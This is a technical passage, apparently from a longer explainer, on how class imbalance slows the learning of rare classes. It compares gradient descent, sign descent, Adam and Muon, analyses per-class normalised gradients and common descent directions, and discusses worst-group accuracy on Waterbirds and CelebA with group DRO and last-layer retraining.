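The most common class limits the step size, since training becomes unstable if α is much larger than 1/π₁. If α equals 1/π₁ and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common class reaches its minimum in one step. The thousandth most common class needs 693 steps to halve its parameter, and the ten-thousandth needs about 6,900. The delay is proportional to rarity in this model because each class has its own parameter, and only that class's examples move it. In the one-parameter example of Bachoc and colleagues, the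 majority and minority share a parameter, so the majority's curvature speeds up both.

Sign descent, a simpler relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount. The factor πₖ changes the size of an entry but not its sign, so the parameters for rare and common classes move equally fast. However, sign descent can overshoot the minimum and oscillate around it. In experiments on the last layer of a small language model, it performed much like Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less, because it leaves the rare classes' entries just as small relative to the others.

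They prove the same contrast for a classifier with cross-entropy loss in which all examples of a class are identical and each class has its own input. In the limit of very small steps, a class's loss under gradient descent falls in proportion to 1/(πₖt), where πₖ is the class's frequency and t is training time, so a class a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, each loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency. No class's loss rises in this setting, so the proof covers the delay in learning rare classes but not the initial rise in their loss. If the model also has an adjustable constant for each class, the losses of rare classes do rise at first.

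The setting favours sign descent because each input lines up exactly with its own set of parameters. Imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. If all inputs were at right angles to one another, the model could learn each example separately, and rare classes would not lag. Real inputs of the same class tend to resemble one another, so this exception is unlikely to help in practice.

The advantage of sign descent also depends on how steeply word frequencies fall. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. As the vocabulary grows, sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs fewer steps than gradient descent if the frequencies follow Zipf's law or fall more slowly. If they fall faster, sign descent does worse. *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt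 To?* (Milligan, 2025) finds that imbalance in the inputs, as well as in the classes, can make gradient descent fail while Adam still works.

However, Adam does not remove the delay. Bachoc and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with AdamW, a common version of Adam. For ResNet18 and 50 minority images, the extra training rose from 292 per cent with plain gradient descent to 465 per cent with AdamW, and it was higher with AdamW in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Lezane and colleagues, who cut the number of cars in CIFAR-10, found that average accuracy on cars over the first 30 iterations was 91.8 per cent with AdamW and 86.0 per cent with plain gradient descent. These results are compatible because AdamW can learn the minority sooner and still leave it further behind in relative terms, if it speeds up the majority even more.

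### Muon and the remaining differences

Muon, a newer training method, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. The gradient of that matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and the strongest usually reflect the most common features of the data. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal, so the updates for rare features are about as large as those for common ones.

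Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained image networks with 20 times as many images in the majority classes as in the minority classes. Muon reached similar test accuracy on the majority classes to a version of sign descent and a method that only rescales the whole gradient. It did better than both on the minority classes, especially early in training.

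Their theory uses a linear model with squared error and an idealised form of Muon. In one of their examples, three classes make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the data. By their formulas, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 takes about 370 steps to bring the largest class's component to 90 per cent of its final value, and about 710 steps to do the same for the smallest. The idealised Muon moves all three components at the same speed, so the smallest class finishes first, after 62 steps, because it has the least distance to cover, and the largest finishes after 80. Both methods reach the same solution, so in this model the minority benefits only if training stops early, as with reweighting.

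There is similar evidence for language models. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a one-layer model Muon learns all classes evenly, while Adam can learn some much better than others, depending on how the model represents its inputs. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) reports experiments with a 9-million-parameter language model on artificial text. As token frequencies became more unequal, the normalised curvature of the loss rose from 1.63 to 2.38 along Adam's steps and from 1.00 to 1.25 along Muon's. The higher the curvature, the sooner a step stops reducing the loss. These results fit the idea that imbalance hinders Adam more, but curvature does not measure how well either method learns rare tokens.

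Lezane and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long the majority-dominated phase lasts. If the minority's contribution to the loss is half as strong, this limit becomes four times as long for gradient descent but only about twice as long for idealised versions of Adam and Muon. Because these are only upper limits, they do not prove that Adam or Muon is faster on any particular problem.

A model can learn a rare word sooner and still learn the wrong probability for it. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) attributes this error to how Adam scales its steps. Training lowers a rare token's probability slightly whenever the token is absent from a batch and raises it a lot when the token appears. Under plain gradient descent, these updates balance when the predicted probability matches the token's frequency. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient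 sizes, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the large increase and enlarges the small decreases that follow, so the predicted probability settles too low.

For a token that appears at regular intervals, and a version of Adam without momentum, Kar derives the ratio of the settled probability to the true frequency. When the intervals are long, it is approximately

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)),

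where κ is the interval between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the running average fades. The ratio is 0.77 for κ = 1, 0.22 for κ = 5 and 0.03 for κ = 10. In a small language model trained on artificial text, Adam with a fast-fading average typically gave the rarest tokens about 7 per cent of the probability they should have had. A slower-fading average raised this to 94 per cent. Large training runs use such big batches that only extremely rare tokens would have a high κ, but it could affect many more tokens when developers adapt a model using small batches. Kar leaves open how much this matters in large language models.

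### From rare words to the people who use them

Kunstner and colleagues sorted text by token frequency, not by who wrote it, so their language experiments don't measure how well models work for people who use rare languages or dialects. They did find the same pattern in GPT2-Small's loss on held-out text, so Adam's advantage there was not just better memorisation.

A group can be rare in the training data without using rare words. A language with its own script may have many tokens that are rare in the training data, so the results probably apply to it fairly directly. Speakers of a dialect mostly use common words but combine them in rare ways or give them rare meanings. The average loss on their writing could then be low because the model predicts the common words well, even if it does poorly on the constructions that set the dialect apart.

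Adam's advantage may not carry over to such constructions either. In the simple models, it comes from giving each class its own parameters, and the last layer of a language model does the same for each token. A grammatical pattern has no parameters of its own and may be spread over ones that serve many other purposes. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam could also help with rare phrases and rules if the middle layers represent them suitably, but they did not test this. Milligan reports that changing the coordinates in which Adam works can improve or destroy its performance, which is another reason not to assume the benefit is general.

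Lezane and colleagues provide some evidence about a hidden group, though their data describe trees rather than people. They trained a network to distinguish lodgepole pine from all other forest types. Aspen, which made up 1.6 per cent of the data, was grouped with the other types and had no label of its own. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 63.9 per cent with AdamW and 51.4 per cent with plain gradient descent. Accuracy on the majority was 91.0 and 88.3 per cent, so aspen was 27 points behind even with AdamW.

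## A training rule that lowers the loss of every class

Adam and Muon can shorten the time a rare class lags behind, but neither guarantees that its loss falls at each step. Francazi and colleagues study a rule that does guarantee this for two classes, under conditions that most large training runs don't meet. Their per-class normalised gradient descent calculates the gradient of each class's loss over all of that class's training examples, scales every gradient to length one, and adds the results. With two classes, the update is

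new parameters = old parameters − η(g₁/‖g₁‖ + g₂/‖g₂‖),

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the class losses L₁ and L₂, and η sets the step size. The scaling removes the extra pull that a larger class gets from its longer gradient.

Each step goes in the bisecting direction that Anand and colleagues proposed, though its length is different.

### Why both losses fall

As before, α is the angle between the two gradients, and a small movement of the parameters changes L₁ by approximately its dot product with g₁. The part of the movement that comes from class 1 contributes −η‖g₁‖, and the part that comes from class 2 contributes −η‖g₁‖ cos α. The total change in L₁ is therefore about

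−η(1 + cos α)‖g₁‖.

Swapping the indices 1 and 2 gives −η(1 + cos α)‖g₂‖ for L₂. The factor 1 + cos α is positive at every angle except 180 degrees, where it is zero, so both losses fall unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

In the earlier example with an angle of 100 degrees, an ordinary step raised the vehicle loss. With normalised gradients, the factor is 1 + cos 100° = 0.83, and both losses fall. If the gradient lengths differ only because of the class sizes, the loss per image falls by the same amount for animals and vehicles.

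This calculation ignores the curvature of the losses, which matters when steps are long. Suppose the gradient of L₁ changes by at most β for each unit of distance that the parameters move. Mathematicians call such a loss β-smooth, and for a smooth loss the approximation is off by at most β/2 times the squared length of the step. That squared length is 2η²(1 + cos α), so the change in L₁ is at most

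−η(1 + cos α)(‖g₁‖ − βη).

L₁ is therefore certain to fall if η is below ‖g₁‖/β, and L₂ if η is below the same ratio for class 2. (Francazi and colleagues bound the step length more loosely, so the limit in their proof is smaller by a factor of (1 + cos α)/2.) For a round, bowl-shaped loss, ‖g₁‖/β is the distance to the bottom of the bowl. Unlike the limit for ordinary gradient descent, this limit doesn't depend on class size, because class size multiplies the gradient and the curvature equally.

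The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Both class losses must be smooth. The theorems don't cover ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The small network in the 60-to-1 experiment uses ReLU, so its results illustrate the theorem without strictly meeting its assumptions.
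- Every step must be short enough for both classes. As a class approaches a flat region, its gradient shrinks and so does the limit on η. Normalised steps don't get shorter by themselves, so a developer who keeps η fixed will eventually exceed the limit.
- Each gradient must come from all of the class's training examples.
- Neither gradient may be zero, since the rule divides by its length, and the two must never be exactly opposed.

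### Where training can stop

Francazi and colleagues also prove a convergence result. If a run has T steps and the step size is a constant divided by √T, each class's smallest gradient norm during the run is at most K/√T, where K does not depend on T. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps.

A short gradient means the loss is nearly flat at that point, not that it is low. The constant K also grows without limit as the smallest value of 1 + cos α approaches zero, so the theorem gives almost no information if the two gradients become nearly opposed while both are still long.

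This can happen even in the one-parameter example of Bachoc and colleagues, where the majority's loss is lowest at x = 0 and the minority's at x = c. If training starts at x = −2c, both gradients point the same way, and each step moves x to the right by 2η. As soon as x passes zero, the scaled gradients are +1 and −1, so they cancel and training stops within one step of the majority's minimum. If training starts at x = 3c, it stops at the minority's minimum instead. Neither outcome violates the guarantee, since no further movement could lower both losses, but the starting point determines which class does better. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the same compromise from either starting point.

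Francazi and colleagues point out that their rule has many more stopping points than ordinary gradient descent, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel whatever their original lengths. They therefore expect results to vary more between runs. They also think the additional stopping points may help explain why their models did better on new images, since the stopping points no longer depend on class sizes.

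Each class provably reaches its lowest possible loss under one more assumption, that the length of its gradient is always at least a fixed multiple of the amount by which its loss exceeds the minimum. A class then cannot get stuck on a flat stretch with a high loss. If the step size decreases on a suitable schedule, the excess loss of each class after T steps is at most a constant divided by T. Both classes can reach their minimum only if a single model can minimize both losses, which is plausible for a very large network on its training data. This is impossible in the one-parameter example, where the gradients become opposed and so break the theorem's other condition.

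### Results against ordinary gradient descent

Francazi and colleagues compared the two rules on image tasks made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The training data were imbalanced, but each class had the same number of test images. The table gives the highest balanced accuracy each run reached on the test images and the number of steps it took to reach a threshold of 70 per cent for tasks with two classes and 30 per cent for the task with ten.

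| Task | Imbalance ratio | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, normalised | Steps, ordinary | Steps, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks and cars | 7 | 80.4% | 82.8% | 272 | 16.8 |
| Horses and deer | 7 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 280 | 12.5 |
| Animals and vehicles | 60 | 73.3% | 87.6% | 2,200 | 122 |
| Trucks and cars, larger network | 7 | 81.0% | 88.8% | 580 | 200 |
| Ten classes | 100 | 41.6% | 50.4% | 170 | 15.5 |
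| One hundred classes | 100 | 13.5% | 14.4% | – | – |

(The table omits the step counts for the last task because the paper lists a threshold of 30 per cent, which neither method reached.)

The largest gain in accuracy was on the animals and vehicles. Within about 200 steps, the normalised version had passed the best result that ordinary training reached in 3,500. Each step took about the same time with either rule, so the normalised version was also faster in running time. The gain was small on the dataset with 100 classes, where neighbouring classes have similar sizes and the rarest have only a handful of images, a shortage that no change to the step can fix.

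In some of the normalised runs, class losses rose at some steps because the step size that gave the best balanced accuracy was larger than the theorem allows. The early collapse of the minority did not return, however. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to use smaller steps and accept slower training. The figures in the table are good evidence that normalising the gradients helps, but they don't show what a run would achieve if every class loss fell at every step.

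### Random batches and equal batches

Most developers compute gradients on small random batches, which adds noise to the true gradient. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise by a factor of about √n, so in a batch with 60 animals and one vehicle, the vehicle gradient is much noisier than the animal gradient. Normalising the vehicle gradient corrects its length but doesn't remove the noise in its direction.

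Suppose the noise from a single image is three times as long as its class's true gradient and at right angles to both classes' true gradients. After a class's batch gradient is scaled to length 1, its component along the true gradient has length 1/√(1 + 9/n), where n is the number of images of that class in the batch. This is 0.93 for the 60 animals and 0.32 for the single vehicle. The vehicle loss changes in proportion to −(0.32 + 0.93 cos α), where α is the angle between the two true gradients, so it rises if α is above about 110 degrees. With full batches, it would not rise at any angle.

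If the batch instead contains 30 images of each class, both lengths are 0.88. The change in each loss is then proportional to −0.88(1 + cos α), so both losses fall at every angle below 180 degrees. This symmetry depends on the two classes being equally noisy, and even then noise in a particular batch can raise one of the losses.

The experiments are good evidence that noise in the gradient's direction caused the problem. When Francazi and colleagues normalised gradients from ordinary random batches, the minority initial drop came back. They then enlarged the minority's contribution just enough that both classes' contributions had the same length along their true gradients. The drop disappeared, and the minority's recall rose from the start. This correction is too slow for practical use because it needs the full gradients, which they recalculated every five steps.

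Drawing equal numbers of images from each class takes much less computation. Whenever the training program runs out of vehicle images, it shuffles them and starts again, which is a form of oversampling. Drawing equal numbers was enough to prevent the drop in every task. The next table shows the highest balanced accuracy on test images with random batches.

| Task | Ordinary batches | Equal batches | Equal batches, normalised |
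|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 81% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| Trucks and cars, larger network | 88.3% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Ten classes | 44.6% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| One hundred classes | 15.2% | 39.2% | 38.0% |

Equal batches account for most of the improvement. Normalising as well added five points for animals and vehicles but almost nothing with ten classes, and it slightly lowered accuracy with a hundred. It probably helps with animals and vehicles because one class is harder than the other and has a longer gradient even when the numbers are equal. Oversampling may also lead the network to memorise the vehicles, since at a ratio of 60 each vehicle image appears in training 60 times as often as each animal image.

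No step size fully restores the guarantee when batches are random. Francazi and colleagues prove that the gradients shrink at the same rate as before, but only down to a level set by the noise from random batches. Even to prove that each class's loss falls on average, they need batches large enough to make that noise small.

### Three or more classes

With more classes, the rule adds up all the scaled gradients. The loss of class k then changes by approximately

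−η‖gₖ‖(1 + the sum of the cosines between gₖ and every other class's gradient).

A class's loss rises if the cosines between its gradient and those of the other classes add up to less than −1. Suppose there are three classes, and the gradients of the first two point in the same direction, at 130 degrees to the gradient of the third. The cosine of that angle is −0.643. For the third class, 1 plus the cosines is 1 − 0.643 − 0.643 = −0.286, so its loss rises. For each of the other two, it is 1 + 1 − 0.643 = 1.357, so their losses fall.

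Francazi and colleagues' theorem for several classes assumes only that no class's gradient points exactly opposite to the sum of the others' scaled gradients. The example satisfies this assumption, since the angle is 130 degrees rather than 180, but the third class still gets worse. The theorem needs a stricter condition, which appears in their proof and is equivalent to the cosines adding up to more than −1.

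Normalising each class's gradient stops a class from dominating because it has many examples, but several classes with similar gradients can still outweigh another class. In the worst case, all the other classes' gradients point in the same direction. The remaining class's loss then rises if the angle between its gradient and theirs is above 120 degrees with three classes, 96.4 degrees with ten, or 90.6 degrees with a hundred. Similar classes can also outweigh another class in ordinary training on balanced data.

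### A direction that lowers every loss

In the three-class example, some directions would lower all three losses, such as the one halfway between the two distinct downhill directions. Optimisation researchers call these common descent directions. A standard way to find one is to take the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients (the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one) and move the parameters in the opposite direction. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), which credits the method to Fliege and Svaiter (2000) and Désidéri (2012), states that if the shortest vector is not zero, a small enough step against it is guaranteed to lower every loss.

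Let d be the shortest weighted average of the class gradients, and let gₖ be the gradient of any class. Every point on the straight line from d to gₖ is also a weighted average of the gradients, so none is shorter than d. Moving from d towards gₖ therefore cannot shorten the vector at first, which means that d · (gₖ − d) ≥ 0, and so d · gₖ ≥ ‖d‖². A step of −ηd then lowers each class's loss by at least about η‖d‖². If the losses are β-smooth, they all fall as long as η is below 2/β.

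If the three gradients in the example all have length one, d is halfway between the two distinct gradients and has length 0.42. All three losses fall by about 0.18η. Under the normalised rule, two would fall by 1.36η and the third would rise by 0.29η. Avoiding harm to the third class therefore greatly slows progress for the other two.

The method stops when d is zero, which happens at a Pareto stationary point, where no direction lowers every loss to first order. Such a point need not be Pareto efficient, because parameters far from it might give every class a lower loss. One class with a zero gradient is enough to stop training, since putting all the weight on that class gives a vector of length zero. In the one-parameter example, training from x = −2c would again end where the majority's loss is lowest. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because it needs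 a separate gradient for each. The language model with 50,608 classes would need that many gradients at every step.

Combining such a method with Adam can destroy the guarantee. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) gives two reasons. Adam's momentum mixes about 10 per cent of the new direction with 90 per cent of an average of past ones, which may no longer lower every loss. Adam also rescales each parameter's entry, which changes the angles between the update and the class gradients. Suppose the common descent method would move the parameters against (1, 1), and one class's gradient is (3, −1). The dot product is 2, so that class's loss would fall. If Adam divides the first entry by 4, the parameters move against (0.25, 1) instead, the dot product becomes −0.25, and the loss rises.

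Their remedy is to skip any parameter that Adam would move the opposite way from the common descent direction. Skipping these parameters lowered the error by 19 to 28 per cent on three physics equations. It usually keeps the step safe for every loss, but they do not prove that it always does. Checking each parameter against every loss separately would guarantee this, but with ten losses and random signs, only about one parameter in a thousand would pass. They did not test the method on imbalanced classes.

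### How often class gradients conflict

These differences matter only if class gradients often conflict. In the simple pixel-based classifier, similar inputs led to opposed gradients. *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) shows that the same happens in a network's last layer when examples from opposite classes have similar features. Such similarity is likely because common network components produce mostly positive features.

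*Class-Specific Branch Attention for Mitigating Gradient Interference under Class Imbalance* measured class gradients at the end of training on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100. The cosine between gradients was −0.38 for aeroplanes and trucks, −0.35 for aeroplanes and ships, −0.32 for cars and trucks, and −0.28 for birds and horses. The normalised rule would easily handle these angles of 106 to 112 degrees if there were only two classes, but with ten, they are wide enough for a rare class's loss to rise if most of the other gradients point in similar directions. The paper selected these pairs because they conflicted most, and it does not report what share of all pairs had a negative cosine. Its results for solar panels need more caution because its list of conflicting pairs includes soiling and shading, which are not classes in its dataset.

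Class gradients can also conflict when the classes are the same size. In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) trained small networks to separate three interleaved spirals, with equal numbers of points from each class in every batch. The average cosine between class gradients was at or close to −0.5 throughout training. When the average is exactly −0.5, the three normalised gradients sum to zero, so the normalised rule would not change the weights, and no common descent direction would exist.

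This happened both in a network with 500 hidden units, which learned the training data almost perfectly, and in one with 50, which got stuck at 70.5 per cent accuracy. The cosine therefore showed that training was close to a stopping point, but not whether that point was a good one.

Ratier-Werbin and colleagues trained the smaller network again with batches that emphasised each class in turn, so that at the peak about 45 of 49 examples came from one class. Accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent on the training data and from 59.2 to 95.1 per cent on new data. In the run they examined closely, the overall training loss rose each time the imbalance peaked, then fell again. They hypothesise that the uneven batches kept the network's weights changing where balanced gradients would have cancelled out. If they are right, a rule that never let any class's loss rise, which they did not test, could have kept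 the network at a solution that was worse for every class.

Conflicts may matter late in training as well. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Long-Tailed Learning via Loss Landscape Geometry*, tracked how well a network's internal features separated the classes in an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Separation peaked for the rare classes after 120 passes through the data and then declined, while it kept improving for the common classes. They did not measure gradients in that experiment, so overfitting to the common classes could also explain the decline.

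### What falling class losses leave open

Even when every class's loss falls at every step, the gap between their losses can grow. Suppose one class's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and another's from 0.90 to 0.80. The gap grows from 0.40 to 0.70. The probability the model gives the true label rises from about 61 to 90 per cent on a typical example of the first class, but only from about 41 to 45 per cent on one of the second.

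The normalised rule can easily widen the gap between the two classes. At each step, each class's loss falls by the same multiple of its gradient's length, so the first class improves four times as much if its gradient is four times as long on average. Scaling the gradients gives the classes equal influence on the direction of the step, but they can still benefit unequally from it. Whether the wider gap is unfair is a separate question, since the second class is still better off than before.

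A class can also improve while some of its members do worse. Suppose a class consists of 90 per cent group A and 10 per cent group B, both with a loss of 0.50. After training, A's loss is 0.30 and B's is 0.90. The class loss is now

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36.

The average loss has fallen from 0.50 to 0.36 although B's loss has almost doubled. B's loss could have risen to 2.30 before the average rose above 0.50.

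A developer who knows which examples belong to B can apply the rule to each combination of class and group. Two classes and two groups make four sets, and a set's loss could rise if the other three gradients all pointed in the same direction, more than 109.5 degrees from its own. The method based on the shortest vector avoids this problem. But the smallest sets would have the noisiest gradients, and neither method can help a group that the data does not record. The loss of each set is still an average, so it can fall while the predictions for some individuals get worse.

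A class's loss can fall even as the model gets more of its examples wrong. Take ten examples of one class in a task with two labels. At first, the model gives the true label a probability of 55 per cent on six of them and 10 per cent on the other four, so it gets six right, with a mean cross-entropy loss of 1.28. After more training, it gives the true label 45 per cent on all ten. The mean loss drops to 0.80 because the model is less confident in its four bad mistakes, but it now gets every example wrong, since recall depends only on which label has the higher probability.

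A low enough loss does limit the number of errors. The model chooses a wrong label only when it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so each error adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. A class with a mean loss of 0.10 therefore has an error rate of at most 14 per cent. At 0.36 the limit is 52 per cent, and at 0.80 there is no limit. In the widening-gap example, this guarantees high recall on the training data for the class that ends at 0.10, but guarantees nothing about recall for the class that ends at 0.80, even though its loss never rose.

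## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds

A method that lowers every group's training loss can at best bring all of these losses close to zero. Ordinary training of a large network often does this too, yet the network can still fail on one of the groups when tested on new data, as the CelebA model did. The best-known demonstration is Waterbirds, an image task Sagawa and colleagues created in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training images show the bird against a matching background, so a model can get most of them right from the background alone.

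### Four combinations of bird and background

Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and grebes, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training data, 95 per cent of each kind have the matching background, which leaves only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

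| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95 per cent. Its recall would also be 95 per cent for each class, so measuring the classes separately would not reveal that it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Seeing this requires measuring accuracy for each combination of class and background.

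In the test data, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, which gives the rare groups enough images to measure accuracy reliably. The researchers calculate average test accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so the average describes performance on new images with the same mix of groups as the training images.

### Perfect in training, 60 per cent in testing

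Sagawa and colleagues trained a version of ResNet50, a standard image network, that had already learned from other photographs. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly. On the test images, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average but 60.0 per cent in the worst of the four groups. If the worst group is the waterbirds on land, which carry 1.2 per cent of the weight, their errors lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

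The network has learned the labels of all 56 images, but not in a way that works for new ones, which is a different problem from learning a minority late. A companion paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, attributes this to a kind of memorisation. A network that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 training images with a misleading background, using details peculiar to each image. A network that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. If the background is the clearer signal, relying on it takes less memorising, and training tends to favour solutions that memorise less. The memorised details don't help with a new photograph of a gull in a forest, so the network classifies the bird by the forest.

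### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model for its worst group instead of the average. If θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g for the loss of group g, group DRO looks for the θ that minimises

max over g of L_g(θ).

This is a minimax objective, meaning it minimises a maximum, and it resembles a principle of justice that gives priority to the worst off.

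Training only on whichever group is worst at the moment can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues use adjustable group weights that sum to one. This leaves the objective unchanged, because a weighted average of the group losses is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then an example from that group.
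2. Calculate the loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by e^(η_q ℓ), where η_q sets how fast the weights change.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose four groups start with a weight of 0.25 each, η_q is 0.01, and the loss stays at 0.1 in three groups and 2.0 in the fourth. After the algorithm has picked each group 100 times, the fourth group has a weight of 0.69 and the others have 0.10 each, a ratio of e^1.9, or about 6.7. In practice, the fourth group's loss would fall as its weight grew, and the weights would then shift more slowly.

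The algorithm adds less than 5 per cent to ordinary training time. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover the bird classifier.

The group DRO objective allows a group's loss to increase. If two groups have losses of 0.1 and 0.5, a model that gives both a loss of 0.3 is better under this objective, although the first group's loss triples. Group DRO therefore guarantees neither per-class monotone decrease nor the no-harm condition.

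### Why the network must not fit everything

With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy to only 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds and made no difference on CelebA. When a network's loss is close to zero on every training example, the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to zero, so neither can be reduced much further.

Group DRO had a large advantage only when Sagawa and colleagues regularised the network to keep it from fitting all the training data. In some runs they strengthened the usual penalty on large parameters, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. In others they stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in the worst group. CelebA's four groups are the combinations of hair colour and sex.

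| Task and setting | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
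| CelebA, one pass | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Average test accuracy was between 91.8 and 97.4 per cent in all twelve cases, so it gives almost no hint of these differences. (Some test figures for a single pass are higher than the training figures, probably because the latter include predictions from early in that pass.)

A strong penalty keeps the network from fitting every training example. In ordinary training, the errors then fall on the smallest groups because they contribute least to the average loss, so using the penalty without group DRO made accuracy on the worst group much lower. Group DRO keeps the worst group's training accuracy high, and the penalty narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of that accuracy carries over to new images.

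Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for landbirds on land, the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant they chose by trial. This term is 7.9 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training reduces the smallest group's loss further. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA. When C was too large, the model did better on small groups but worse on large ones.

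They also compared group DRO with fixed weights that give every group equal influence. In a third task, MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. After tuning, the worst-group test accuracies were as follows, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
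|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Fixed weights failed on MultiNLI because they ignore how hard each group is to fit, whereas group DRO responds to the losses themselves.

On all three tasks, average accuracy was lower with group DRO than with ordinary training, so at least one group must have become less accurate. On Waterbirds, most of the 3.5-point drop must have come from the two large groups, because the small ones count too little in the average to account for it. A developer who required that no group lose accuracy would therefore have to reject the group DRO model, even though it did better on the worst group.

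These figures also depended on favourable tuning conditions. The researchers chose their settings using separate Waterbirds images with group labels and balanced backgrounds. They expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the images used for tuning are as unbalanced as the training data.

### When a larger network is worse

Bachoc and colleagues recommended larger networks for minorities that the data does not record, but larger models can do worse on new data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, with weights that gave each group equal influence. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of test images in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60 per cent.

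For Waterbirds, they varied the number of features available to a simple classifier. Its worst-group error was 26.6 per cent with 90 features and at least 42.4 per cent with enough features to fit every training image. In both tasks, the average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the larger model.

In simulations, increasing model size did no harm when the groups were equally large or when the misleading feature carried no information. This led the researchers to an unusual remedy, discarding data until all groups are as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5 per cent of the total. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so a network gains nothing by relying on it. Large models trained on such subsets did about as well as small models trained on all the data, both on average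 and in the worst group. Weighting the examples is less effective because the weights stop mattering once a large network fits every example.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in forests may still have learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on data like Waterbirds and tested it on the same kinds of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 per cent with the original backgrounds and 93.7 per cent with grey ones. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4 and 94 per cent. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds scored 95.5 per cent.

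The earlier layers of such a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them to produce the class scores. The results suggest that the features describe the birds well but the last layer gives too much weight to the background. This is compatible with the memorisation account, which is about the features a network relies on, not all the features it has learned.

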